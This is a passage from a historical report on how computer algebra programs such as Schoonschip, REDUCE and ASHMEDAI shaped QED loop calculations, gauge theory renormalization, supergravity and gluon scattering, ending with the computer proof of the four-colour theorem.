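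Michael Levine wrote ASHMEDAI as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, for a thesis on how stars lose energy through neutrinos. The program was simple even by the standards of the time. Remiddi recalls that it allowed products but not powers, and that a user who needed 1/X would define a variable called IX and tell the program to replace X times IX with 1. Because memory was short, Levine had the program take one term at a time through two stages of a calculation and erase the intermediate result before starting the next term, so it never had to store the whole intermediate expression at once.

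| | Schoonschip | REDUCE | ASHMEDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Assembly | LISP | Assembly, later FORTRAN |
| Speed and memory | By Veltman's estimate, 30 times as fast as LISP programs, with a twentieth of the memory | Slower, and needed much more memory | Could handle longer products of Dirac matrices than REDUCE |
| Where it ran in the early 1970s | A few centres with large computers made by Control Data Corporation (CDC) | Many makes of computer | Mainly Levine's own circle in Pittsburgh |

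Veltman was promoting his own program when he gave these figures, but others also found Schoonschip very fast and economical. This efficiency came with inconvenience for its users. When Remiddi moved from CERN to Pisa in 1969, he and his colleagues had to drive to Bologna, where the nearest suitable computer was, to run their calculations.

### Measurement against theory, 1969–1972

In the mid-1960s QED agreed with experiment well enough that few physicists saw an urgent need to calculate more loops. In 1969 a new measurement of α differed from earlier ones by three standard deviations, a gap that chance would produce about once in 370 tries. Physicists put the new value into their formulas, and after experiments improved further, the predicted Lamb shift clearly differed from the measured one.

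The Lamb shift is a small energy difference between two states of hydrogen that would have the same energy if loops did not matter. Its two-loop correction requires seven diagrams. Maximilliano Soto had worked through all of them by hand in 1966. Nobody had checked his result because, according to Harlander and Martinez, the work was tedious and nothing seemed to be wrong.

Appelquist and Brodsky (1970), in *The Order 4 Electrodynamic Corrections to the Lamb Shift*, redid the calculation at Stanford. They used REDUCE to take the traces and turn the diagrams into integrals, which they then evaluated numerically. Their result disagreed with the earlier calculations. It raised the predicted Lamb shift by 0.35 ± 0.07 megahertz, or about one part in 3,000, which brought the prediction into agreement with recent experiments.

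Other groups repeated the work with a different program, which mattered because people may be slow to question an answer that removes an awkward disagreement. Most of these groups used Schoonschip at CERN, and Riccardo Barbieri, Juan Alberto Mignaco and Remiddi recomputed all seven diagrams. As a check, they also calculated the two-loop term in the electron's magnetism and got the same answer that André Petermann had worked out by hand in 1957. Their results for the Lamb shift broadly confirmed the new value. *A new value for the Lamb shift* (Petermann, 1972) later improved that value by using an exact result for one of the seven diagrams.

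The three-loop term in the electron's magnetism took much more work. It involves 72 diagrams, but some are mirror images of each other, which leaves 40 distinct ones. Several teams divided these up.

| Distinct diagrams | First calculation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in which a closed electron loop joins four photon lines | Aldins, Brodsky, Dufner and Kinoshita, with REDUCE | Calmet and Petermann, 1973 |
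| 7 in which a photon line contains a simple electron loop | Brodsky and Kinoshita, with REDUCE | Calmet and Perrottet, with Calmet's own LISP program |
| 3 in which a photon line contains a more complicated insertion | Mignaco and Remiddi, with Schoonschip | Calmet and Perrottet, with Calmet's own LISP program |
| 28 with no closed electron loops | Levine and Wright, 1971, with ASHMEDAI | Kinoshita and Cvitanović, 1972, with Schoonschip, and partly with REDUCE and by hand |

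The total agreed with the precise measurements of the late 1960s, and the corresponding total for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, also agreed with experiment. This agreement gave physicists more confidence in both QED and the programs. Confidence in each depended partly on confidence in the other, but separate teams using different programs and computers were unlikely to make the same mistakes.

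For the Lamb shift, the computer made the calculation faster and the result more reliable. Soto had worked through the seven diagrams alone but made errors. People could also find such errors by hand, given time. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll calculated the two-loop magnetic term in 1950, and Petermann and Charles Sommerfield corrected it with pencil and paper seven years later.

The three-loop term was probably out of reach without computers, mainly because of the numerical work. Alvaro de Rújula, Benny Lautrup and Petermann did three of the 28 hardest diagrams by hand before checking them with Schoonschip. If each of the 40 distinct diagrams took six months, the algebra would take one person twenty years, as long as Delaunay's took, but unlike his it could be shared among several people. But the algebra only produces integrals, and evaluating one numerically means computing a long formula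 at a great many points in several dimensions, which is far beyond hand calculation. Exact formulas would have avoided this step, but in 1973 Levine and Ralph Roskies could find them for only six of the 28 diagrams, even with ASHMEDAI.

### Renormalization, integration and the physicist at the console

The programs handled traces well. Levine needed three minutes of computer time for the Dirac matrices in one of the difficult three-loop diagrams. Jacques Calmet, who worked on the same problem in Marseille, wrote that the algebra no longer posed any real difficulty. Three other parts of the work still needed people.

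One was renormalization. Many loop integrals are infinite if taken literally, because arbitrarily large momenta contribute too much. The infinities cancel once the physicist rewrites the answer in terms of the electron's measured charge and mass, but this has to happen before anyone can calculate a number. In 1970 each type of diagram needed its own careful treatment. Brodsky and Toichiro Kinoshita tried to design a more algebraic procedure that would suit a computer, but the procedures required more judgement as they became more algebraic.

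Physicists also had to evaluate the integrals from Feynman diagrams. These integrals have sharp spikes, and ordinary Monte Carlo sampling often missed them or gave meaningless results. Physicists did better with routines that divided the region into small boxes, sampled each one, and then took more samples where the function varied most. People had to put the integrals into a suitable form before the computer could sample them, and the result was an estimate with an error margin instead of a formula.

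The physicist also had to keep expressions from exceeding the computer's memory. The CDC computer at CERN had 64 kilowords, or about half a megabyte. Whether a calculation fitted could depend on which substitution the physicist made first or when they multiplied out a bracket, and no known procedure could make those choices well. John Campbell and Hearn wrote in 1970 that the physicist at the console was still the only supervisor for such decisions.

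These bottlenecks affect how to interpret Hearn's report, in *Computation of algebraic properties of elementary particle reactions using a digital computer* (1966), that REDUCE did six months' work in fifteen minutes. Six months is roughly 1,000 working hours, so the IBM 7090 he used was about 4,000 times as fast. But the figure covers only the algebra, not the time Hearn spent writing the program.

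*Semi-Centennial REDUCE* (Norman, 2025) gives a comparison closer to what a user would have noticed. In the 1970s Norman's co-author, Stephen Watt, had to do two similar calculations in general relativity. On a supervisor's advice he did the first by hand, which took three months. He then learned REDUCE and finished the second in a weekend. The second took about one-thirtieth as many working days, counting the time he spent learning the program but not the years others had spent writing it. Doing the first calculation must also have helped him with the second.

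### The automated theoretical physicist

In 1970 Campbell and Hearn described a set of programs that started from a theory of how particles interact, generated the diagrams, did the algebra and some of the integrals, and produced a prediction. The programs handled only the simplest cases and did no renormalization. Still, at a conference in Los Angeles in 1971, Hearn said that the dream of "a completely automated theoretical physicist" looked a little closer than it had two or three years earlier. Calmet said in 1972 that an automated QED physicist was no longer out of reach. Neither had in mind a machine that would invent theories. Hearn said at the Los Angeles conference that computers had so far contributed nothing to that task, since nobody understood how an Einstein arrives at a new idea.

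Hans Bethe, who had watched computers enter physics since the Manhattan Project, was more doubtful. In a 1970 introduction to a book on computers in the physical sciences, he praised what computers had done but argued that they only carried out orders: "Their answers cannot be more intelligent than the questions they are asked." He did not expect much from programs that learn and did not want computers to become independent.

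Veltman said in the early 1970s that there were probably more algebra programs than problems, and that "most of these programs cannot solve any of the problems." He thought that people who wrote programs without a physics problem of their own would miss the real difficulties. He had written a rival program and had reasons to be harsh, but his remark is a useful correction to the success stories.

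Fifty years later, Hearn's hope had partly come true. Harlander and Martinez report that software now handles calculations with no loops or one loop from start to finish. The user of the program MadGraph5_aMC@NLO types in which particles collide and which come out, sets the energies and masses, and gets a prediction to compare with experiment. In 2024, two-loop problems still differed too much for a general automatic method, and three-loop problems were even further from automation.

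Hearn had expected an artificial-intelligence program to take over the physicist's judgement, but physicists mostly found procedures that made that judgement unnecessary.

Physicists were also slow to adopt the tools they had. Harlander and Steinhauser's *Automatic Computation of Feynman Diagrams* (1998) describes a 1979 calculation of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles that feel the strong nuclear force. Physicists did much of the work without computers, including traces that Schoonschip could have computed sixteen years earlier. The next order of precision took more than ten years, and physicists still worked through the diagrams largely by hand, so they had to leave out some important checks.

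### From three loops to five

Renormalization became easier first, as substitution replaced most of the judgement it had required. In the early 1970s Gerard 't Hooft and Veltman, whose work on theories of the weak force also relied on Schoonschip, developed a method called dimensional regularization. They calculated loop integrals as if space and time together had D dimensions, where D need not be a whole number. The infinities then appear as terms such as 1/(4 − D), which a program can handle like any other symbol. When the physicist substitutes the measured charge and mass, these terms cancel, and D can then approach 4.

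Integrals took longer. In the early 1980s Konstantin Chetyrkin and Fyodor Tkachov showed how to turn many of them into algebra. A one-dimensional example gives the idea. Let J(n) be the integral of 1/(1 + x²)ⁿ over all x. The expression x/(1 + x²)ⁿ is zero at both ends of the line, so the integral of its rate of change must be zero. Working out that rate of change gives

J(n + 1) = (2n − 1)/(2n) · J(n)

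Once we know J(1) = π, we get J(2) = π/2 and J(3) = 3π/8 without doing any more integrals. Similar equations connect the integrals from Feynman diagrams and reduce a very large number of integrals to a small set of "master" integrals.

For years, finding the right combination of equations for each type of diagram took great ingenuity. In 2000 Stefano Laporta published a systematic procedure for writing down the equations for many integrals and solving them together as one system. The system can contain millions of equations, so physicists again need programs that can handle enormous intermediate expressions.

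Many of them use FORM, a version of Schoonschip that runs on practically any computer. Jos Vermaseren began it in 1984 and had it ready in 1989. Veltman had always refused to write a portable version, insisting that other programming languages were too inefficient. In the 1990s physicists used FORM to calculate, to four loops, how the strength of the strong nuclear force changes with energy. The calculation required about 50,000 diagrams, more than any group could have worked through by hand.

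For the electron's magnetism, physicists have now reached five loops.

| Loops | Diagrams | What physicists know about the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Exact value, ½ |
| 2 | 7 | Exact formula |
| 3 | 72 | Exact formula |
| 4 | 891 | More than 1,000 digits, but no complete formula |
| 5 | 12,672 | Numerical estimate |

The five-loop estimate recently went through a test like those around 1970. Kinoshita and three colleagues in Japan calculated it, and Sergey Volkov did so independently. Their results agreed for the 6,318 diagrams that contain closed electron loops. For the other 6,354, Kinoshita's group got 7.60 ± 0.14 and Volkov got 6.82 ± 0.09. A gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a million.

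Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, looked for the cause. The two calculations had divided the work differently, so the team first had to derive equations to compare the results diagram by diagram. No single diagram showed a clear disagreement, but in 98 of the 389 integrals that made up the Japanese calculation, many tiny differences were in the same direction and added up. The team recalculated those 98 with the same method and far more sample points, and the total fell to 6.80 ± 0.13, in agreement with Volkov.

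Both groups had done the algebra correctly. The problem came from numerical integration, which had also been a weak point in 1970. This time it did little harm, because the disputed amount changes the predicted magnetism by less than half the uncertainty in the best measurement. A different kind of calculation may provide another check. *QED 5-loop on the lattice* (2024) approaches the five-loop problem by numerical simulation on a grid of points, using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

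### Machines and algorithms

The contributions of faster computers and better methods are hard to separate because each made the other more useful. In the 1960s, most of the gain came from the computer. Physicists already knew how to calculate a trace, and Schoonschip and REDUCE did it faster and without slips. Computers also soon improved. The CDC 6600, which CERN acquired in 1965, had about ten times the processing power of the IBM 7090, according to the University of Michigan's *Schoonschip* page. But if Veltman's estimate is even roughly right, the choice of programming language on the same computer made a bigger difference than this increase in processing power.

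New methods mattered more in later decades. Monte Carlo sampling gains digits so slowly that no computer could have used it to produce 1,000 digits of the four-loop coefficient. Laporta obtained them by reducing the integrals with algebra and then evaluating the master integrals to very high precision. At five loops, where nobody has managed the same reduction, two groups with large computers spent years getting about two digits. Laporta's method still needed a computer, because it produces millions of equations. Harlander and Martinez conclude that the main advances came from solving mathematical problems and finding new algorithms, which fits the evidence for everything after the traces.

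They also suggest that the success of these programs, and the prospect of automating diagram calculations, may have discouraged physicists from looking for methods that needed no diagrams. Physicists instead put enormous effort into calculating more and more diagrams.

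## 1968–1986: computer algebra in gauge theory, supergravity and gluon scattering

Veltman wrote Schoonschip for a calculation about the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Lalli, in *Prof. Dr. Martinus Justinus Godefriedus Veltman > Research Profile*, reports that when the program first ran, in 1963, Veltman did not know the gauge theory he would later study. Gauge theories are the family that includes the Standard Model, today's theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity. In 1999 Veltman and his former student 't Hooft won the Nobel Prize for putting the theory of the weak force on a sound footing. In the week of the prize, the software company Wolfram (1999) announced that Veltman had devised Schoonschip mainly for his work on gauge theories, but the dates rule this out. It is harder to say what the program contributed after 1963, partly because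 the accounts differ.

### Infinities that a theory can absorb

In QED, the electron's measured charge and mass are enough to absorb the infinities from loop diagrams. A theory is renormalizable if a fixed, finite list of measured constants does the same, however many loops the diagrams have. In other theories, extra loops keep producing new kinds of infinity, each of which requires another measured constant. Iliopoulos (2025) explains in *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* that such a theory needs infinitely many constants and so has no predictive power. Physicists can still use it as an approximation at low energies, where diagrams without loops are accurate enough.

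Fermi's theory of the weak force was not renormalizable. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills generalized electromagnetism, which provided a possible replacement. A Yang–Mills theory has several particles similar to the photon, but they carry charge, so they act on one another. A symmetry called gauge symmetry relates these particles and keeps the infinities under control, but it seemed to require that they have no mass. The weak force has a very short range, so its carriers must be heavy. Physicists could add a mass to the equations, but this broke the symmetry, and it was not clear whether the infinities would still cancel.

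### Veltman's two-loop problem

In 1963, Veltman studied a charged particle whose magnetic strength could take different values, and he used Schoonschip to find the value that left the fewest infinities. Iliopoulos gives the magnetic strength as e(1 + κ)/2m, where e is the particle's charge, m its mass and κ an adjustable number. Many infinities cancel when κ = 1, the value in a Yang–Mills theory that groups the particle with the photon. The result was a clue to Yang–Mills theory, but Lalli says that Veltman made the connection only later.

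In 1968 Veltman began to study Yang–Mills theory with a mass simply added. He changed the rules for the diagrams by adding a fictitious particle, and showed that the theory was renormalizable with one loop, but it failed with two. He and his student J. Reiff also found that shrinking the mass to zero did not give the same answers as starting with no mass. This is because a massive particle of this kind can be polarized in three directions and a massless one in only two, and the third direction still affects the results however small the mass becomes.

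't Hooft (2015), in *The Evolution of Quantum Field Theory*, credits the program with showing Veltman there was "something wrong with the physics of the Yang-Mills theory." The abstract of Veltman's paper, *Generalized Ward identities and Yang-Mills fields* (1970), emphasizes identities, equations that connect different diagrams, and also mentions detailed two-loop results. Lalli also stresses the formal methods that Veltman learned while trying to understand the failure. These accounts are compatible, since identities can show which terms ought to cancel while a program does the algebra, but they make it doubtful that the program found the problem alone.

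### What 't Hooft added

't Hooft became Veltman's doctoral student in 1969. The next summer he attended a school in Cargèse, Corsica, where Benjamin Lee and Kurt Symanzik lectured on the sigma model, a theory in which particles gain mass although the equations keep their symmetry. In *Gauge Theory and Renormalization*, 't Hooft (1994) recalls asking both whether their methods would also work for Yang–Mills theory. Both told him to ask Veltman.

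Veltman doubted the sigma model's way of producing mass because it would give empty space an enormous energy, with gravitational effects that nobody sees. He had also nearly convinced himself that no acceptable extra particle could cure the infinities. He and 't Hooft agreed that 't Hooft would first work out the theory without mass and then try to add mass.

For the second step, 't Hooft added a field φ whose energy is lowest at some value F instead of at zero. The equations keep their gauge symmetry, but the field settles at F throughout space. Writing

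φ = F + η

separates this constant value from the variations around it, η. Terms in which F multiplies the photon-like particles act as a mass for those particles, and the added field also supplies their third direction of polarization. What remains of η describes a new particle, now called the Higgs boson. 't Hooft had learned from the sigma model that the value at which the field settles has little effect on the infinities, so most of his argument for the massless theory still worked.

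Peter Higgs, François Englert and Robert Brout had published this mechanism in 1964, and Steven Weinberg had used it in a theory of the weak force in 1967. 't Hooft had essentially reproduced Weinberg's theory before he read about it.

Veltman ran calculations on a large computer in Amsterdam. In Utrecht University's *Father of his own school of physics*, 't Hooft remembers him returning one day and shouting, "It seems like we've found something!", although some details still needed correcting. Such a calculation is a demanding check because the infinite parts have to cancel exactly, and one wrong factor in the rules will usually prevent that.

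However, a program could check only diagrams with a particular number of loops, and a renormalizable theory has to work for any number. A failure at two loops had been enough to reject Veltman's earlier theory, but successful runs could not prove that 't Hooft's was renormalizable. To prove this, 't Hooft needed identities that hold for all diagrams and a way of handling the infinities without breaking the symmetry. He first tried adding a fifth dimension, which worked only for one loop. Using six or seven dimensions did not help with more loops, and he and Veltman then developed dimensional regularization.

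Accounts also differ on who did what. Utrecht University's *Nobel Prize* says that 't Hooft's proof came first and that Veltman then developed computational methods for testing the predictions. It omits the earlier work with Schoonschip that 't Hooft describes. Wolfram credits Veltman with defining the problem and 't Hooft with working out the mathematics. 't Hooft wrote in 1994 that, on Veltman's explicit instructions, he would not say who had contributed what to dimensional regularization.

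The evidence suggests that Schoonschip played a smaller part in 't Hooft's work than is popularly claimed. It provided a clue, probably helped to rule out one approach, and helped to check the next. 't Hooft found his solution by combining two existing theories, and he based his proof on general reasoning about diagrams. The program's later influence is easier to establish. Heuer (2021), in *Homage to Martinus Veltman and the Standard Model*, says that the program helped physicists calculate the Feynman diagrams needed for precise tests of the theory. Physicists combined such calculations with measurements to predict the top quark's mass correctly before experimenters found the particle in 1995.

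### A thousand coefficients that had to vanish

Peter van Nieuwenhuizen, another of Veltman's students, was an early recipient of Schoonschip. In 1976 he used a different program, written in Fortran, to decide whether a new theory of gravity was consistent.

He, Daniel Freedman and Sergio Ferrara wanted to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs each force-carrying particle with a partner of the type that makes up matter, and each matter particle with a partner of the type that carries forces. In their theory, supergravity, the particle that carries gravity (the graviton) has a partner called the gravitino. The theory's equations all follow from one expression, the action. Supersymmetry transformations mix the graviton and gravitino fields, and the theory works only if these transformations leave the action unchanged.

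The possible changes in the action can be grouped by how many gravitino fields are multiplied together. Chamseddine and West (2022), in *The role of the 1.5 order formalism*, report that the three physicists showed that all terms with up to three gravitino fields cancelled. That left the terms with five. In *Personal recollections of the early days* (2016), van Nieuwenhuizen recalls about 1,000 of these, each with a whole-number coefficient that the Fortran program had to evaluate. A single nonzero coefficient would have meant that the proposed theory failed. They were all zero, and the group submitted its paper on 29 March 1976.

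A mistake in the theory or the program would probably have left some nonzero coefficients, so the result was strong evidence. But readers could not follow the calculation on paper, and it did not show why everything cancelled.

Stanley Deser and Bruno Zumino had a more elegant version of the theory by 28 April. Chamseddine and West say that Deser and Zumino spent only two sentences on whether the action was invariant. Some months later Chamseddine and West, then doctoral students, published a derivation that covered all the terms. They are describing the importance of their own work, but the derivation is only about a page long, and a specialist can check it.

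The derivation depends on a shortcut that a small example can show. Take

A = xy − ½y²

and choose y so that a small change in y has no effect on A. This requires x − y = 0, so y = x. To find how A changes with x, we could substitute y = x, get A = ½x², and find that the rate of change is x. But we could also treat y as fixed. The rate of change is then y, which again equals x. The change in y makes no difference, because we chose y that way.

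In supergravity, the spin connection corresponds to y. It describes how directions in space and time compare from one point to the next, and it depends in a complicated way on the graviton and gravitino fields. Treating it as fixed avoids most of the algebra, including the many terms with five gravitino fields.

From the computer check, the three physicists knew that their theory was consistent and that they could publish it. The derivation let other people verify this themselves, and physicists have since used the same method for supergravity theories in all dimensions. By the definitions used here, the program gave a speed-up, with a lead of only a few months. Neither the program nor the derivation showed that supergravity describes nature. Veltman later called supersymmetry and string theory "figments of the theoretical mind", and no experiment has found a gravitino.

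### Quantum gravity at two loops

Physicists also wanted to know whether Einstein's theory of gravity was renormalizable. In 1973 't Hooft and Veltman found that gravity without matter has no infinities at one loop that affect physical predictions. This follows from general arguments, because the possible infinite terms involve the square of the curvature of spacetime. Einstein's equations for empty space make some of them zero, and a geometrical identity removes the rest. The argument fails when matter is present, and van Nieuwenhuizen, Deser and others found infinities at one loop when they added light or electrons.

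At two loops, general arguments could not settle whether gravity is finite, even without matter. They allow a divergent term with three factors of curvature, which Einstein's equations do not make zero. If its coefficient were zero, gravity without matter would be finite at two loops, as it is at one. Otherwise, physicists would have to add a constant that Einstein's theory does not contain.

Finding the coefficient took a huge amount of algebra. In QED, the rule for a point where an electron meets a photon has one term. Bryce DeWitt counted 171 terms in the rule for a point where three gravitons meet, and 2,850 for four. Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti did the two-loop calculation with a computer and published the result in 1985 and a fuller account in 1986. They found a coefficient of 209/2880, multiplied by a power of π and other standard factors. Anton van de Ven confirmed the result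 with an independent calculation in 1992.

The calculation settled the question, but the number 209/2880 turned out to mean less than it seemed. In 2015 Zvi Bern and colleagues showed that it changes when certain fields are added, even though these fields have no particles of their own and so should not affect physics. In 2017 Bern and three colleagues derived much more simply how the physical prediction depends on the energy scale, using diagrams only indirectly. This simpler derivation came more than thirty years after the computer calculation, whereas the one for supergravity took only a few months to appear.

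### The Parke–Taylor formula

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together. They obey a Yang–Mills theory, so they scatter one another. In the mid-1980s physicists planning experiments at new accelerators needed to know how often two gluons would collide and produce four. The simplest calculation, with no loops, requires 220 diagrams. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor worked out the answer in a form that a computer could evaluate quickly, but the formula still filled several pages.

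They then noticed that one part of the answer followed a simple pattern, and in 1986 they proposed a formula for any number of gluons. In the notation that physicists now use, it is

A(1⁻, 2⁻, 3⁺, …, n⁺) = ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩)

Here A is an amplitude, a complex number that physicists use to calculate the probability of a collision, and n is the total number of gluons. The plus and minus signs show whether each gluon spins in the direction of its motion or the opposite way, with all the gluons treated as outgoing. The formula applies when exactly two gluons, here 1 and 2, have a minus sign. Each bracket ⟨ij⟩ is a complex number that depends on the momenta of gluons i and j. Its size is given by

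|⟨ij⟩|² = 2EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θ)

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the two energies, in units where the speed of light is 1, and θ is the angle between the gluons. When two neighbouring gluons in the list travel in almost the same direction, their bracket is close to zero. Because it is in the denominator, the amplitude is large, so gluons often come out close together.

The formula covers one ordering of the gluons around a circle. To get a probability, physicists combine the different orderings, include the strength of the force and the gluons' charges, and square the result. The formula stays just as short with more gluons, while the number of diagrams rises to 34,300 for eight and more than ten million for ten.

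Parke and Taylor tested the formula but did not prove it. They compared it with known results for four and five gluons and checked it numerically against their own calculation for six. They also showed that it behaves correctly when two gluons become parallel, and invited string theorists to find a more rigorous proof. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it in 1988 by building each amplitude from amplitudes with fewer gluons.

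The computer confirmed a pattern that people had guessed, but it could not check every n, so Berends and Giele's proof mattered. The formula gives some support to Harlander and Martinez's suggestion that automated diagram calculations discouraged physicists from looking for other methods, since the 220 diagrams show no sign of such a short answer. Physicists have since found many other compact formulas for gluon scattering, some recently with the help of AI.

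### Would these results have come anyway?

In supergravity and gluon scattering, computer programs gave physicists good reason to believe an idea before anyone could prove it or explain it simply. A proof or simple explanation often follows such evidence, but not always. Van Nieuwenhuizen quotes a message from Bern listing several versions of supergravity whose infinities cancel, in calculations with up to four loops, although no standard symmetry argument predicts it. Physicists were still looking for an explanation of these cancellations.

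Other physicists were already close to several of the results. Lee and Jean Zinn-Justin soon published a more general proof that Yang–Mills theories are renormalizable, according to *La Physique Théorique des Hautes Energies en France* (2023). Andrei Slavnov and John C. Taylor independently extended 't Hooft's identities, and other groups independently invented dimensional regularization. None of this work depended on Schoonschip. Without 't Hooft and Veltman, someone else would probably have completed the proof within a few years.

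But hardly anyone was trying to do so before 1971. Iliopoulos remembers a study group at CERN that discussed Weinberg's 1967 paper, decided it was uninteresting and forgot about it. Around 1970 he and two colleagues presented a Yang–Mills theory of the weak force to an audience that included Weinberg, who did not connect it with his own paper. Lee had many of the necessary methods by then, yet he referred 't Hooft back to Veltman. Lee and Zinn-Justin also had the advantage of starting after 't Hooft had shown that a proof was possible.

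Without a computer, supergravity would probably have arrived soon too, although Rudolf Haag, a pioneer of supersymmetry, had tried to build a similar theory and failed. Berends and Giele's method would probably have led someone to the Parke–Taylor formula within a few years. The two-loop result for gravity is the most likely to have come much later. Its simpler derivation, in 2017, used methods that physicists had developed partly by studying why gluon amplitudes are so short.

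## 1976–2005: the four-colour theorem and proofs no person can check

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem by computer in 1976, and every correct proof since then has also used a computer. Mathematicians have waited fifty years for a proof that people can follow, whereas a derivation of supergravity's consistency that people could follow appeared within months of the Fortran program that showed it.

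The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suspected this in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

### Kempe's argument

Mathematicians usually replace each country with a dot and draw a line between two dots when their countries share a border. The task is to colour the dots so that any two joined by a line have different colours. Extra lines only make this harder, so it is enough to study maps with as many lines as possible, in which every region between the lines is a triangle. The number of lines at a dot is its degree.

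Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest dots. If we remove a dot, four colours are enough for the rest, because it is a smaller map. If we can always put the dot back and give it one of those four colours, the map didn't need five, so no such map exists.

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof along these lines in 1879, as Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. A dot with three neighbours or fewer is easy, since at least one colour is free. A dot with four neighbours causes trouble only if they have four different colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed every path that uses only red and green dots. There are two possibilities:

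- No such path reaches the green neighbour. We can swap red and green on all these paths, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing dot.
- A path does reach the green neighbour. Together with the missing dot, it makes a closed fence with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No blue–yellow path can cross the fence, so we can swap blue and yellow starting from the blue neighbour, and blue becomes free.

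Mathematicians call a connected set of dots in two colours a Kempe chain.

With five neighbours, one colour can appear twice, for example in the order red, blue, green, blue, yellow. If no red–green chain links the green neighbour to the red one, or no green–yellow chain links it to the yellow one, a single swap frees a colour. If both chains exist, they form two fences. Kempe then swapped blue with yellow at the first blue neighbour and blue with red at the second. Each swap is safe on its own because a fence contains it. But the fences can cross at a green dot, and the first swap may then turn yellow dots in the second fence blue. The second swap can then spread through the gap to the red neighbour and turn it blue, so blue is not free.

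Kempe's proof stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found this mistake in 1890. He also salvaged part of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

### Discharging

Kempe could ignore dots with more than five neighbours because every map has a dot with five or fewer. To see this, let V be the number of dots, E the number of lines and F the number of triangles, including the region outside. Euler's formula gives

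V − E + F = 2

Each triangle has three sides and each line borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Substituting for F gives E = 3V − 6. Adding up the degrees d of all the dots counts every line twice, so the degrees total 6V − 12, and

sum of (6 − d) = 6V − (6V − 12) = 12

We can think of a dot of degree d as having an electric charge of 6 − d. The total charge is positive, so at least one dot has a positive charge, which means its degree is five or less.

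A configuration is a small group of connected dots with given degrees. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map that might be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. A configuration is *reducible* if no smallest counterexample can contain it, as Kempe showed for a dot of degree four. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. Kempe's set was unavoidable, but he had not shown that a dot of degree five is reducible.

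In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced that dot with two larger configurations: two adjacent dots of degree five, and a dot of degree five next to one of degree six. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch later developed a method that shows why one of them must appear when no dot has a degree below five. If neither appears, all the neighbours of a degree-five dot have degree seven or more. Each degree-five dot, which has a charge of 1, then gives ⅕ to each of its neighbours.

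- A dot of degree five ends with 0.
- A dot of degree six started with 0 and still has 0.
- A dot of degree seven started with −1. Its neighbours form a ring, and no two degree-five dots are next to each other, so at most three of the seven have degree five. It ends with −1 + ⅗ = −⅖ at most.
- Dots of higher degree end further below zero.

No dot now has a positive charge, yet the total must still be 12. This is a contradiction, so one of Wernicke's configurations must appear. Haken named the method discharging. Different rules for moving the charge show that different sets of configurations are unavoidable.

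### Why the plan had to wait for computers

Larger configurations are more likely to be reducible but take more work to test. In 1913 George Birkhoff tested a diamond of four dots, all of degree five, surrounded by a ring of six more. The ring can be coloured in 31 ways, treating colourings that differ only in the names of the colours as the same. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe's swaps can turn each of the other fifteen into one of those sixteen. The number of colourings roughly triples with each dot added to the ring.

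| Dots in the ring | Colourings to check |
|---|---|
| 6 | 31 |
| 10 | 2,461 |
| 12 | 22,144 |
| 14 | 199,291 |
| 18 | more than 16 million |

In 1948 Haken, then a student, attended a lecture by Heesch in Kiel. He recalled being told that a proof might need some 10,000 cases, and that 500 were already done at about one a day. At that rate the rest would take 26 years, but the harder cases were far bigger. Appel and Haken later estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of them. Edward Moore built a map showing that any proof of this kind needs at least one large case, a configuration surrounded by a ring of twelve or more regions.

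The first computers used on the problem were too slow. Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher, had a program running for Heesch in Hanover by November 1965. Each extra dot in a configuration's ring multiplied the running time by about four. A typical ring of twelve could take six hours, a ring of thirteen took up to 61, and a ring of fourteen was not feasible. Heesch and Dürre estimated that the whole job could take up to 50,000 hours. A faster machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could handle rings of fourteen, although one such configuration ran for 26 hours in 1971 and turned out not to be reducible by Kempe's swaps. By then Heesch had about 8,900 configurations to deal with, some with rings of eighteen. Appel and Haken estimated that a thousand rings of eighteen would take a fast computer more than eleven years.

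Haken looked for a better list. Heesch could often tell at a glance whether a configuration was reducible, and had found three features that seemed to prevent reducibility. Haken decided to build an unavoidable set without these features, and to test its configurations only when the set was nearly ready. Computer specialists said his approach could not be programmed. Appel, an experienced programmer, disagreed and offered to program it.

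From late 1972, Appel and Haken ran the program, studied the output and changed the discharging rules, repeating this about every two weeks. They later recalled that the program combined the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own. But they did the discharging for the final version by hand, because rewriting the program would have taken too long. Working by hand also let them adjust the rules whenever a configuration caused trouble, and they kept every ring to fourteen dots or fewer. With help from Haken's daughter Dorothea, they used 487 rules and examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods. A graduate student, John Koch, wrote a fast test for reducibility, and computers tested some 2,000 configurations.

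The computers ran for about 1,200 hours. Better hardware helped, and Appel and Haken thought one new machine had saved them two years. The better list of configurations probably mattered more, because avoiding rings of eighteen cut the computation for each configuration concerned by a factor of about 4⁴, or 256. They announced the proof in July 1976 with 1,936 configurations and published it in 1977 with 1,482.

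The computer was enabling, as this report defines the term. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for 124 years, nobody could have done the checking by hand, and nobody has since found a proof that doesn't use a computer. Appel and Haken were less essential than the computer. Frank Allaire in Canada expected to finish a similar proof within months, and colleagues expected Walter Stromquist at Harvard to finish his within a year.

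### Simpler proofs and a formal one

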